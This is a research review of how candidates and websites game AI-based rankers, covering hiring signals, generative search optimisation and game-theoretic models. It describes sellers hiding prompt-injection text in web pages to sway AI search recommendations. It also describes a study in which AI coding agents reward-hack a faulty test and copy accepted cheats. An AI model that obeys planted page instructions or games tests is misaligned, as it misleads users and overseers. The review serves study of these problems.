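Experiments usually report the average gain of the k candidates who adopt a tactic, which can be written G(k). Since ranks always add up to the same total, the abstainers' average loss must be k·G(k)/(N − k). If the candidates are equally good, the incentive for one more of them to adopt is that loss plus the gain they would have as an adopter:

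G(k + 1) + k·G(k)/(N − k).

If G(k) falls in a straight line to zero at full adoption, this sum never changes. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain from rewriting product pages fell steadily toward zero, starting at 0.36 places for a sole adopter. If that decline was a straight line, the incentive was still 0.36 places when nearly everyone had adopted, so the shrinking average gain was no reason for sellers to stop. The incentive fades only if the gain falls faster than a straight line.

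That probably happened in the résumé experiment by Baxi and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a sole adopter gained 4.158 places, which moved each of the other nine candidates down 0.46 places on average. With eight adopters, each abstainer loses four times what each adopter gains, so the incentive to adopt can be strong even when the average gain is small. But the share of adopters who rose had dropped by then, which suggests that the praise itself was losing its effect.

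Chu and Hou's skincare experiment shows the incentive fading more directly. Invented brands got no recommendations without the marketing language, so an adopter's incentive to use it was its entire share of recommendations. With nine adopters, that share was only 0.7%, whereas splitting all recommendations evenly among them would have given each about 11%.

The web-page experiment by Sourirajan and colleagues had the opposite result. On average, a page that added quotations had a share about 0.4 points below the baseline, but an unchanged page's share was 2.0 points below it. Once all four rivals had rewritten their pages, every method that used a single tactic did worse than the baseline.

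Whether the incentive to game lasts therefore depends on the evaluator and the tactic, and few experiments measure whether it does. Martinez recommends testing several adoption levels, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and recording what happens both to those who use the tactic and to those who don't.

### A prisoner's dilemma in AI search

An early experiment on search engines found that gaming them left everyone worse off. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) set up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two AI search services, to recommend a product from the site. Some pages hid instructions to the LLM in tiny white text. When invented cameras competed with real brands on Bing, the hidden text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly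 above the real cameras' 57.9%.

The researchers then had four listings compete and varied how many of them used hidden text. A seller gained by adding hidden text no matter how many others already used it. But when all four used it, each was recommended less often than when none did.

This could not happen in a complete ranking, where one candidate's loss is another's gain. But an AI search engine can recommend several products or none, and Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. The attacks reduced the total number of recommendations, so the sellers would have lost even if hiding the text had cost nothing. Puerto and colleagues contrast this prisoner's dilemma with their own zero-sum result, but a zero-sum contest for rank is also a prisoner's dilemma if gaming has a cost smaller than the incentive.

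In a related test, the LLM chose among plugins, add-on services that could fetch the news. One described itself as neutral, while the others each drew on a single outlet and could exaggerate their merits. GPT-4 Turbo rarely chose the neutral plugin, so the others always had a reason to exaggerate, although they were chosen less often when several did it. Claude 3 Opus preferred the neutral plugin by default. One plugin could override that preference by exaggerating, but when several exaggerated, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none, which removed most of the incentive to exaggerate.

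Nestaas and colleagues usually named their own site in the query, which few real users would do. The models date from early 2024, and Microsoft was already building further protections when the paper came out. The experiment is good evidence that such a dilemma can arise, but it can't show how large the effects are now.

### When the same competitors meet again

Websites compete for the same searches for years, so each could hold back for fear of starting a fight. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two providers. In each period, they split a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that provider takes the whole market. If both succeed, the providers split a market worth only β, because manipulated answers drive users away. A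 provider's average payoff in one period is

- ½ if neither attacks
- ½ + p/2 − c if it attacks alone
- ½ − p/2 if only its rival attacks
- ½ − (1 − β)p²/2 − c if both attack.

With p = 0.5, β = 0.4 and c = 0.025, the payoffs are as follows.

| This provider | Rival abstains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Attacks | 0.725 | 0.400 |

Each provider does better by attacking, whether or not its rival attacks, though the gain is smaller when the rival does (0.15 instead of 0.225). Yet both would prefer the 0.5 each they get when neither attacks to the 0.4 each they get when both do.

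Repetition allows retaliation. Suppose each provider abstains until the other attacks, then attacks forever. Peace lasts if the providers care enough about the future, which Hu measures by δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The condition is

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²),

or about 0.69 in the example. If the victim retaliates only once, δ must be at least 0.9. A cost that attackers pay only once also deters them less than one they pay every period, and raises the first threshold from 0.69 to 0.75. When providers differ, peace depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking.

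Hu's most surprising result is that a defence can increase the gain from attacking by making attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose δ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and an attack that succeeds with probability p costs c = 0.1p². Compared with lasting peace, the total gain from starting to attack is then 0.5p(1 − p). A search engine that cut the success rate from 90% to 50% would nearly triple this gain, from 0.045 to 0.125, because less reliable attacks cost less and, once the rival retaliates with equally unreliable ones, the two do less damage to the market they share.

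If attackers can choose any success rate up to a cap, they choose 50% whenever the cap allows it, so lowering the cap from 100% to 60% changes nothing. A cap below 50% reduces the gain from attacking but never removes it, because a weak attack costs almost nothing. Adding a fixed cost to every attack works better. In the same example, a cost of about 0.104 per period, or a tenth of the market, would deter attacks at every success rate.

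These results assume that each provider sees whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real providers see rankings and citations rather than their rivals' hidden tactics, and calls the assumption a best case for cooperation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) instead models a repeated game with partial monitoring, in which the search platform also adapts. Job applicants are worse off than websites because they seldom face the same rivals twice, so they have almost no way to punish anyone who games.

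Hu also extends the model to many providers and concludes that cooperation is easier to sustain when many of them attack, because the attackers have to share the proceeds. But the condition uses the gain over baseline, which compares an attacker's payoff with what it would earn if nobody attacked. Suppose ten providers compete, attacks always succeed and each attack costs 0.02. The ninth attacker earns about 0.09, less than the 0.10 it would earn if nobody attacked, but it would earn nothing if it abstained while the other eight attacked. The comparison with peace can explain why the group would like an agreement not to attack, but the ninth provider still earns more by attacking once the other eight do.

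### When gaming becomes more costly for everyone

Gaming by others can also change what gaming costs. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) return to the example of parents who buy books to get their children into a school, and point out that books would become more expensive if every family did this. In their model, each candidate's payoff is the benefit of a higher score, minus the cost of changing their features and the harm from other people's changes. They prove that candidates settle into a single stable pattern if the harm is symmetrical between each pair of candidates and the costs and harms together rise steeply enough.

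One version of the model includes the risk of an audit. A university may overlook one false claim to be top of the class, but twenty such claims from the same school would look suspicious. Suppose a candidate who exaggerates by x gains x, loses x², and loses a further 0.9x²y² to audit risk when everyone else exaggerates by y. Without the audit risk, each candidate would choose x = 0.5. With it, they all settle at about 0.43. The audit risk therefore reduces gaming by about a seventh without penalizing honest candidates.

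In another version, the harm comes from crowding. Some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in underpopulated areas. If many make the promise just to get in, rents there rise for sincere applicants too. A harm that grows with a candidate's own gaming gives them a reason to game less, but a harm that falls equally on everyone leaves the incentive unchanged. Hossain and colleagues also assume that candidates care about their scores rather than their ranks, so the model leaves out the main reason for gaming in a contest with limited places.

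### Cheating that spreads by example

Gaming can also spread among people or AI systems that aren't competing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

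Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

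The agents weren't competing for places, and they lost nothing when a teammate cheated. Cheating was the only way to pass the test whether or not anyone else had cheated, so the incentive stayed the same while behaviour changed. Vaid suggests two explanations, that the accepted cheat may have signalled permission or that it may have shown agents how to cheat.

When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it, which suggests that the method itself was useful. Seeing that a cheat had been accepted also mattered, since adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when a sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record without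 that sentence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the team experiments, because after the first cheater, Vaid did not control who had a cheating neighbour. The amount of cheating also depended on the problem. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

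Imitation and competition call for different remedies. Warnings worked well against imitation if they came early. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a contest for limited places, warning a candidate that rivals are gaming could persuade the candidate to join them. Imitation can also spread tactics that don't work, if applicants copy a trick they have seen online and never learn whether it helped.

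### What stops the spread?

A high enough cost stops a tactic from spreading. In the ideal contest for rank, the incentive to game is the same however many candidates already do it, so if all candidates face the same cost, either nobody games or everyone does. A small increase in cost can therefore either have no effect or end the practice. But text is cheap to change. Hu cites attack experiments that cost about $15 to $450, which is very little for a seller with $100,000 of profit at stake.

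Rejecting candidates caught gaming is a weak penalty when most honest candidates are rejected too. With ten equal applicants for one job, an honest applicant has only a 10% chance, so the first to game improves their odds unless the employer catches at least 90% of those who try. If the other nine are all gaming, an honest applicant gets the job only if the employer catches all nine, so honesty gives better odds only when the employer catches more than about 77% of those who game. A penalty that lasts beyond the application, such as a ban from applying again, would deter gaming at lower detection rates.

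Detection is more effective when honesty makes success likely. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model researchers who can either study their field deeply or use AI to produce many papers without understanding it. The recruiter interviews them, and those who understand the field always pass. Suppose the recruiter hires everyone who has many papers and passes. If a job is worth W, deep study costs an extra δ and the interview catches a fraction τ of those who lack understanding, a strong researcher who can produce many papers either way will study deeply if

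τW ≥ δ.

If the effort of deep study equals 30% of the job's value, the interview needs to catch only 30% of the candidates who skip it to make deep study worthwhile. But the recruiter has to care about the result. If having many papers is enough to justify hiring someone, the only stable outcome in the basic model is that nobody studies deeply. When papers alone aren't enough, there is still a stable outcome in which nobody studies deeply and the recruiter hires no one, because passing the interview is no longer evidence of understanding.

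A better tactic can also stop an old one from spreading, though gaming continues. In the experiment by Sourirajan and colleagues, a method that adapted to the competing pages was more effective than quotations. A website owner who could use that method would have had good reason to abandon quotations, and so would the owner's rivals.

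## If everyone games, does the ranking become accurate again?

The ranking can become accurate again if gaming raises every score by the same amount. If all ten applicants in the earlier example used the four-point tactic, every score would rise by 4, B would still come first, and the correlation between score and quality would return to 0.84. But the ranking can stay inaccurate even when everyone uses a tactic if some candidates gain more than others, if scores reach a maximum, or if the tactic hides the differences that the evaluator relied on.

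### When everyone gains the same

A larger pool shows what happens on the way to full adoption. Suppose quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Without gaming, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Now let a random share p of the candidates use a tactic that adds 2 points. Because some candidates have the extra points and others don't, the scores gain a variance of 4p(1 − p) that has nothing to do with quality. The correlation becomes

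1/√(1.25 + 4p(1 − p)).

| Share who game | Correlation | Pairs ranked in the wrong order | Average quality of the top tenth by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 15% | 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 19% | 1.18 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 23% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 27% | 1.29 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 19% | 1.53 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 15% | 1.57 |

The tactic distorts the ranking of the whole pool most when half the candidates use it. When everyone uses it, the distortion disappears, because everyone gains the same points and the order stays the same.

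An employer who hires only the top tenth is hurt most at a much earlier stage, when about a fifth of candidates game the evaluator. Those candidates take 82% of the places, so the employer is mostly hiring from a fifth of the pool and accepts two in five of them. When half the candidates game it, they take 98% of the places, but the employer accepts only one in five of them and can be choosier.

Full adoption may also be a long way off. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, workers with access to an AI cover-letter tool used it for only 18.8% of their bids. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) estimates that 56% of applicants submitted at least one probably AI-generated essay. Both figures are far from 100%, though neither measures gaming.

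The calculation assumes that adoption is unrelated to quality. The correlation rises slightly, to 0.92, if only the better half of the candidates game, but falls to 0.25 if only the weaker half do. Weak candidates often have more reason to game, so partial adoption may reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

When every candidate games, the ranking returns to its original order, but a given score no longer means the same thing. An employer who accepts everyone above 1.43 takes the top tenth when nobody games, but 69% of the pool when everybody does. That employer has to raise the cutoff by 2 points to get the original selection back. An employer who fills a fixed number of places from the top of the ranking doesn't need to make this correction. *Strategic Ranking* also draws this distinction between ranking and classification.

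### When some candidates are better at gaming

Now suppose that everyone games, but half the candidates gain 1 point and the other half gain 3, perhaps because they pay for a better tool. The average gain is still 2, yet the correlation is only 0.67, exactly as low as when half the pool used the uniform tactic. If s is the standard deviation of the gains, and the gains are unrelated to quality, the correlation at full adoption is

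1/√(1.25 + s²).

The average gain doesn't appear in the formula, so a tactic that adds 20 points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, while one that adds anywhere from 0 to 4 points may make it less accurate.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) builds a general theory around this kind of difference. Each person in the model has two hidden traits. The natural action is what the person would do if nobody were judging them, and gaming ability is how easily they can go beyond it. An observer who sees only what someone does can't tell a strong candidate from a good gamer. As people gain more from looking good, or as gaming gets easier, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

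A companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a simpler version that makes it possible to put numbers on the loss:

score = natural quality + m × β × gaming ability.

Here β is the weight the evaluator's user gives to the score, and m stands for the stakes or how easy the score is to manipulate. There is no measurement error, so without gaming the correlation would be 1. Suppose the two traits are independent and each have a variance of 1, and the user keeps adjusting β until it best predicts quality from the scores candidates actually produce. The adjustment stops where m²β³ + β = 1.

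| m | Weight on the score (β) | Correlation with natural quality | Correlation with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

As m rises, the user trusts the score less, which weakens the incentive to game, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. At m = 10, the score mainly measures gaming ability. (Committing in advance to an even smaller weight on the score would help, but that would be a redesign.) If everyone had the same gaming ability, the score would reveal quality perfectly at any m.

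A score can therefore become less accurate when more people use it. If landlords start checking the credit scores banks rely on, borrowers have more to gain from managing their scores, and the banks may learn less from those scores. Frankel and Kartik call this a new externality, since the landlords don't bear the banks' loss.

These results leave open whether a cleverer rule could still separate good candidates from good gamers. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that there is a limit to what any rule can do. The employer in their model has a fixed number of places, sees each applicant's credentials and can ask for reports, such as cover letters or take-home assignments. Applicants can inflate their reports, and those with more gaming ability can do so more easily. The employer may use any rule, including one that gives applicants different chances of being hired.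 Qian and Yu prove that as gaming ability becomes more spread out among applicants with the same credentials, the value of the reports falls to zero under every possible rule, so the employer eventually does no better than if it hired on credentials alone.

The proof compares two applicants with the same credentials. If one is better by x but the other has g more gaming ability, no rule can make the better applicant's chance of getting the job more than c(x/g) higher than the other's. Here c(u) is the cost, as a share of the job's value, of inflating a report by u times one's gaming ability. If the gap were any larger, the other applicant could profit by submitting the same report as the better one. With c(u) = u², an applicant who is one point better can have an advantage of at most 25 percentage points over a rival with 2 more units of gaming ability, and at most 1 percentage point over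 a rival with 10 more.

The result depends on how much gaming ability varies. If it ranges from 1 to 101, the reports are worth little. If it ranges from 100 to 101, nearly everyone is a much better gamer than before, but the differences are small and the proof no longer applies. It is therefore unclear whether AI makes this problem worse. A free tool that everyone uses equally well would narrow the range, while expensive tools or uneven skill at prompting would widen it. Qian and Yu also show that the reports can lose their value arbitrarily slowly, so an employer can't tell from the theorem how wide a range is tolerable.

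### When scores hit a ceiling

Even if everyone gets the same boost, the ranking stays less accurate when the scale has a maximum. If scores in the pool with a correlation of 0.89 are capped at 2, fewer than 4% of candidates reach the cap without gaming, and it makes almost no difference. If everyone adds 2 points, half the candidates reach it and tie for first place.

The correlation falls only to 0.77, because the evaluator can still rank the weaker half. But an employer that wants the top tenth has to choose at random from the half with full marks, and the average quality of its hires falls from 1.57 to 0.71. Frankel and Kartik call this "pooling at the top" and give tests with a maximum score as an example. An LLM that marks applications from one to ten can have the same problem.

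Psychologists have long faced this problem with personality questionnaires, which job applicants often answer too favourably. According to *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, this inflation would be harmless for comparing people if scores had no limit and everyone's shifted by the same amount. Real questionnaires meet neither condition, because their answer scales are short and only some people exaggerate. The paper cites an estimate that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good points. In the uniform-boost model, that adoption rate would reduce the correlation to about 0.69.

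The research on faking fits both explanations. In its review of earlier work, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking raises average scores and narrows their spread, as a ceiling would, and also makes the questionnaires worse at predicting performance. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* reports that faking also changes the order of the test-takers. Unequal faking can cause this by putting a weaker answer sheet above a stronger one, which a ceiling alone can't do because it only creates ties.

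### When the tool hides the differences

The boosts so far were added to a score that still contained all the original evidence of quality. A writing tool can remove some of that evidence. Suppose a screener judges applicants by their cover letters, and clear thinking shows in the writing. If an LLM writes most of every letter, a point of quality might change the score by only 0.2 points:

score = 0.2 × quality + constant + error.

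With the same error variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.25), or 0.37. The constant is irrelevant, as before. Everyone has adopted the tool and nobody has an advantage in using it, but the ranking remains poor because the differences in quality have shrunk and the error hasn't.

The ranking becomes less accurate as more candidates use the tool, and recovers only slightly when everyone does. If the constant is 2, the correlation is 0.75 when a tenth of candidates use the tool and 0.45 when half do. It falls to a low of about 0.32 at around 90% adoption, then rises to only 0.37 at full adoption.

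This calculation assumes that the tool doesn't change the error. If it shrank the error in the same proportion as quality, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the correlation, at 0.89. A tool could also make the evaluator more accurate by correcting awkward prose that hides real experience, as in the earlier example of the nurse. If it removed most errors of this kind from everyone's letters, cutting the error variance to 0.05 without changing the evidence of quality, the correlation would rise to 0.98.

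Which of these effects is larger depends on the job and the tool. The 0.37 figure is an illustration, and actual losses may be much smaller. For instance, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study in which applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4 to 9%.

A simulation of repeated rewriting also found a lasting but modest loss. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rank documents from C-SEO Bench for 20 queries in each of the benchmark's six domains. They then identified the features that distinguished the top tenth, and had another model rewrite a random selection of the other documents to share those features without inventing facts. They repeated this for 20 rounds. About 29% of the documents outside the top tenth were due for rewriting in each round, so nearly every document that stayed outside it would have had at least one rewrite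 attempted.

In all six domains, the winning features were less closely related to quality, as judged by a third model, at the end than at the start. The rank correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality fell by 0.068 on average, and for web questions it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. Rewriting towards randomly chosen features caused much smaller changes in the three domains where the researchers tried it, so optimizing for the ranking, rather than rewriting in general, probably caused the decline.

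The quality of the documents stayed about the same in several domains and rose in retail. The experiment also measured how well the winning features tracked quality, which isn't quite the same as the ranking's accuracy. That relationship was weak at the start, so it had little room to fall. Still, after 20 rounds of widespread adaptation, it had not returned to its starting level in any domain.

### When gaming makes the ranking better

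Gaming can improve a ranking if the best candidates are also the best at gaming. Suppose everyone games, and gaming adds a constant plus one point for every point of quality a candidate has. The score is then 2 × quality + constant + error, and its correlation with quality rises from 0.89 to 0.97. The candidates' quality hasn't changed, but gaming has doubled the score gap between strong and weak candidates while the error has stayed the same size.

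Gaming makes the ranking more accurate only if the gains from it are closely correlated with quality. If the gains have a standard deviation of 1, that correlation must be more than about 0.72. At 0.5, the score's correlation with quality is 0.83, which is higher than the 0.67 for unrelated gains but still lower than without gaming. Gaming can help here only because the original score contained error. In Frankel and Kartik's version, where the natural action reveals quality perfectly, gaming can only reduce accuracy.

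The evaluator's user may also value the ability to game. An applicant who can make a thin record sound impressive might be good at sales. Suppose performance depends equally on natural quality and this ability, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. If nobody games, the score's correlation with performance is 0.63, because the score doesn't reflect the ability to game. If everyone games and gains one point per unit of ability, the score reflects both traits and the correlation rises to 0.94.

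Something like this seems to have happened in Brazil. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test, which was used to hold schools to account in some cases and to decide admission to the country's top universities in others. When admission was at stake, the score gap between richer and poorer students widened, which fits the idea that wealthy students prepared more for the test. Yet the scores better predicted how students would do at university.

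That is a counterexample to the claim that higher stakes always make a score less informative, but it doesn't show that gaming alone made the scores more informative. Preparation may have been partly real improvement, if it taught students something they later used. Or the students who prepared may have been the ones who would have done well anyway. Either way, the scores became more informative to universities, and poorer students fell further behind.

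### The cost of restoring the order

As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, candidates can end up back in their original order without recovering what they spent on gaming. The employer is no worse off in that case, because the ranking is the same as it would have been without gaming.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate how much people spend in a contest that reveals everyone's quality perfectly. Better candidates find it easier to produce an impressive signal, and each does just enough to stand apart from those below. Suppose the benefit of appearing to have quality θ is proportional to θ^β, and the cost of any given signal is proportional to 1/θ^σ. The share of the benefit that candidates spend on signalling is then

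β/(β + σ).

Here β is how steeply rewards rise with quality, not the weight on the score as in the earlier model. In the textbook case β and σ are both 1, so candidates spend half of what they gain. If σ is 3, meaning better candidates have a larger cost advantage, candidates spend only a quarter.

A harder test doesn't reduce this share, because when the signal is harder to produce, candidates produce less of it. Lower stakes don't reduce it either, because spending falls in proportion to the benefit. More competition raises it. If N candidates compete for one job, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, a candidate of quality θ is the best of them with probability θ^(N − 1). So β = N − 1, and with σ = 1 the share is (N − 1)/N. Ten applicants for one job spend 90% of what the contest is worth to them, and a hundred spend 99%.

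These shares compare the contest with a world in which candidates could prove their quality without spending effort or money, which is rarely possible. They also leave out what the employer gains from hiring the right person, so a contest with a high share of waste may still be worth holding.

The spending is harder to defend when the signal no longer affects who gets hired. Qian and Yu show that this can happen, because an employer who doesn't bear the applicants' costs has no reason to drop a useless requirement. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 1, gaming ability ranges from 100 to 101, and the employer requires a report of 100 from applicants whose credentials are already good enough. With c(u) = u², meeting the requirement costs each of them between 96% and 100% of the value of the job. They all meet it, and the employer hires exactly the people it would have hired on credentials alone.

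## What happened to cover letters once AI could write them?

On Freelancer.com, a large online market for short jobs, workers who tailored their cover letter to the job used to have an advantage. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes tailored letters, and two research teams have used the site's records to study what happened. Mostly human employers read these letters, so the studies are evidence about how a signal loses its value rather than about how automated scorers behave.

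### Why a tailored letter meant something

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can reveal quality even if it has no value of its own, as long as it is easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones. Suppose that tailoring a letter adds $2 to what a worker can expect to earn from applying. A programmer who has built many similar websites can read the advertisement and sketch a solution in two minutes, or $1 of their time. Someone who barely knows the software needs ten minutes, or $5. Only the first programmer tailors the letter, so the employer can infer skill from it. The same can happen if tailoring is equally hard for both but the suitable worker has more to gain, perhaps because they expect to finish the job and earn a good review. If a tool makes tailoring effortless, both workers do it and the employer learns nothing from it.

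In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that letters on Freelancer.com worked roughly this way before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They studied 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of only a minute and a half from opening an advertisement to applying. But when the same worker spent longer on a letter, it tended to be more tailored. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer applying were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating.

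To measure tailoring, the researchers had an LLM mark each letter from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about the specific job, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details, and four were more general, such as clear English. The job-specific marks counted double, but a letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on those five.

Before ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their price by about $26. Employers rewarded the job-specific part of the score, while the general part made no detectable difference. By the spring of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase helped only as much as a price cut of about $15.

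Scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so similarity between letters doesn't explain why employers trusted them less. But a high score no longer indicated a good worker. Before ChatGPT, each extra point went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker would complete the job with five stars. Afterwards, the estimate was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out an effect of the old size. This comparison covers only workers who got the job, so employers' choices may have distorted it. Even so, it is the most direct evidence from the site that the letters lost validity and that employers were right to trust them less.

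### What the tool changed

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at the tool's launch on 19 April 2023. They used more than 5 million letters, sent between January and September 2023, for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. It wrote about 17% of the letters sent after the launch, and workers submitted more than three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button.

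To isolate the tool's effect, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among workers who gained access with the change among those who didn't. This design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier. Workers on the expensive plans were much more active, and if they also took up GPT-4 faster, a simple comparison would include some of GPT-4's effect in the estimate for the tool. Cui and colleagues therefore assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month, and they count only the changes after that. If the more active workers were still learning to use GPT-4 that summer, the estimates are too high.

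Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and the result held under moderate departures from the assumption about trends. This average effect is small because workers with access still wrote most of their letters without the tool. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained the most.

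Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5.2%, from 7.4% of applications to just under 7.8%. This result is not robust, because it would be twice as large without the adjustment for GPT-4, and small differences in the groups' underlying trends could account for all of it. Even if the effect is real, it is closer to a measure of workers' incentive to adopt AI than of their gain relative to a market without AI, because it compares workers with and without access when many rivals were already using AI.

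Employers' response to tailoring changed much more. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, and its correlation with job offers disappeared. The drop began within a month. The correlation with callbacks fell by about half among employers who had hired on the site before, and by just over a quarter among the others. It also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some of those workers may have been using ChatGPT instead, but anyone who still tailored letters by hand benefited less from doing so.

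Meanwhile, the correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, rose by 22%. Reputation became more important only when employers were choosing whom to talk to, and its effect on the final offer did not detectably change. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation became more valuable. Before ChatGPT, a reputation score one standard deviation higher helped a worker about as much as cutting their price by $28, and by 2024 the equivalent figure was $46.

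The evidence for these market-wide changes comes from before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so the tool may not have caused all of them. Galdin and Silbert found that the reward for tailoring started to fall soon after ChatGPT came out, months before the site had its own tool.

Effort may still matter. Among letters drafted by the tool, about three more minutes of editing was associated with an increase in the chance of winning the job equal to about two thirds of the average chance. This compares letters by the same worker, but workers may edit more when a job suits them, so it doesn't prove that editing helps.

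### Why the totals can hide a loss

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in the prices workers asked for and received. This suggests that the volume of business held up, but it doesn't show that employers still hired the right people.

Galdin and Silbert tried to estimate whom employers would hire if letters carried no information. They built a structural model, which uses people's past choices to estimate their preferences and then predicts what they would choose under different conditions. Each worker in the model has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Employers use the letter to guess the worker's ability. Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe ability either, so they inferred it from effort. If two workers had the same amount to gain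 from a better letter and one put in more effort, they concluded that effort came more easily to that worker and treated this as higher ability.

They estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters.

| Simulated outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | Down 19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% |
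| Share of jobs filled | From 40.9% to 40.2% |
| Average winning price | Down 5% |
| Workers' total net benefit | Down 4% |
| Employers' total net benefit | Up by less than 1% |

In the model, more capable workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to get hired when employers choose mainly on price. Employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less for the less capable workers they hire.

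This simulated loss is compatible with the steady totals that Cui and colleagues observed, because an employer who hires a weaker worker instead of a stronger one still fills the job. In the model, the share of jobs filled falls by only 0.6 percentage points even when letters are useless. The real change was also less extreme than the simulated one, because the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by only about half during the months that Cui and colleagues studied.

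A 5% fall in prices should be easier to notice, but a partial loss of information would probably cause a smaller fall. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning price fell by about 5% after ChatGPT came out. But the number of applications per job more than doubled over the same period, which could also have pushed prices down.

Employers could also have relied on reputation to keep filling jobs, without recovering the information they had lost. In the model, reputation, country and the time a worker took to find the job together explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. This covers only the ability that used to show in letters, so reputation may still be a good guide to other things employers value.

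The 19% figure is a prediction, and neither study measured the ability of the people employers hired after the change. The simulation also assumes that only the letters changed after ChatGPT, but AI may have made some weaker workers better at the job itself.

### Can evaluators still recognise experts?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that could measure screening accuracy directly because the researchers already knew which writers were experts. The 4 to 9% loss of accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. The researchers asked 343 people to write job applications or start-up pitches, in one field where they had experience and in another where they had none. Participants wrote each application or pitch unaided, then could revise it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, recruited for their experience of hiring or investing,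 read a selection and estimated the probability that each writer was an expert. These evaluators knew which applications and pitches had involved ChatGPT.

ChatGPT made the pitches look slightly better and more alike, and the variance of their ratings fell by about 9%. With or without ChatGPT, evaluators put the average probability that a writer was an expert at 45%, when the true share was about 50%. But with ChatGPT they became less certain about which writers were the experts.

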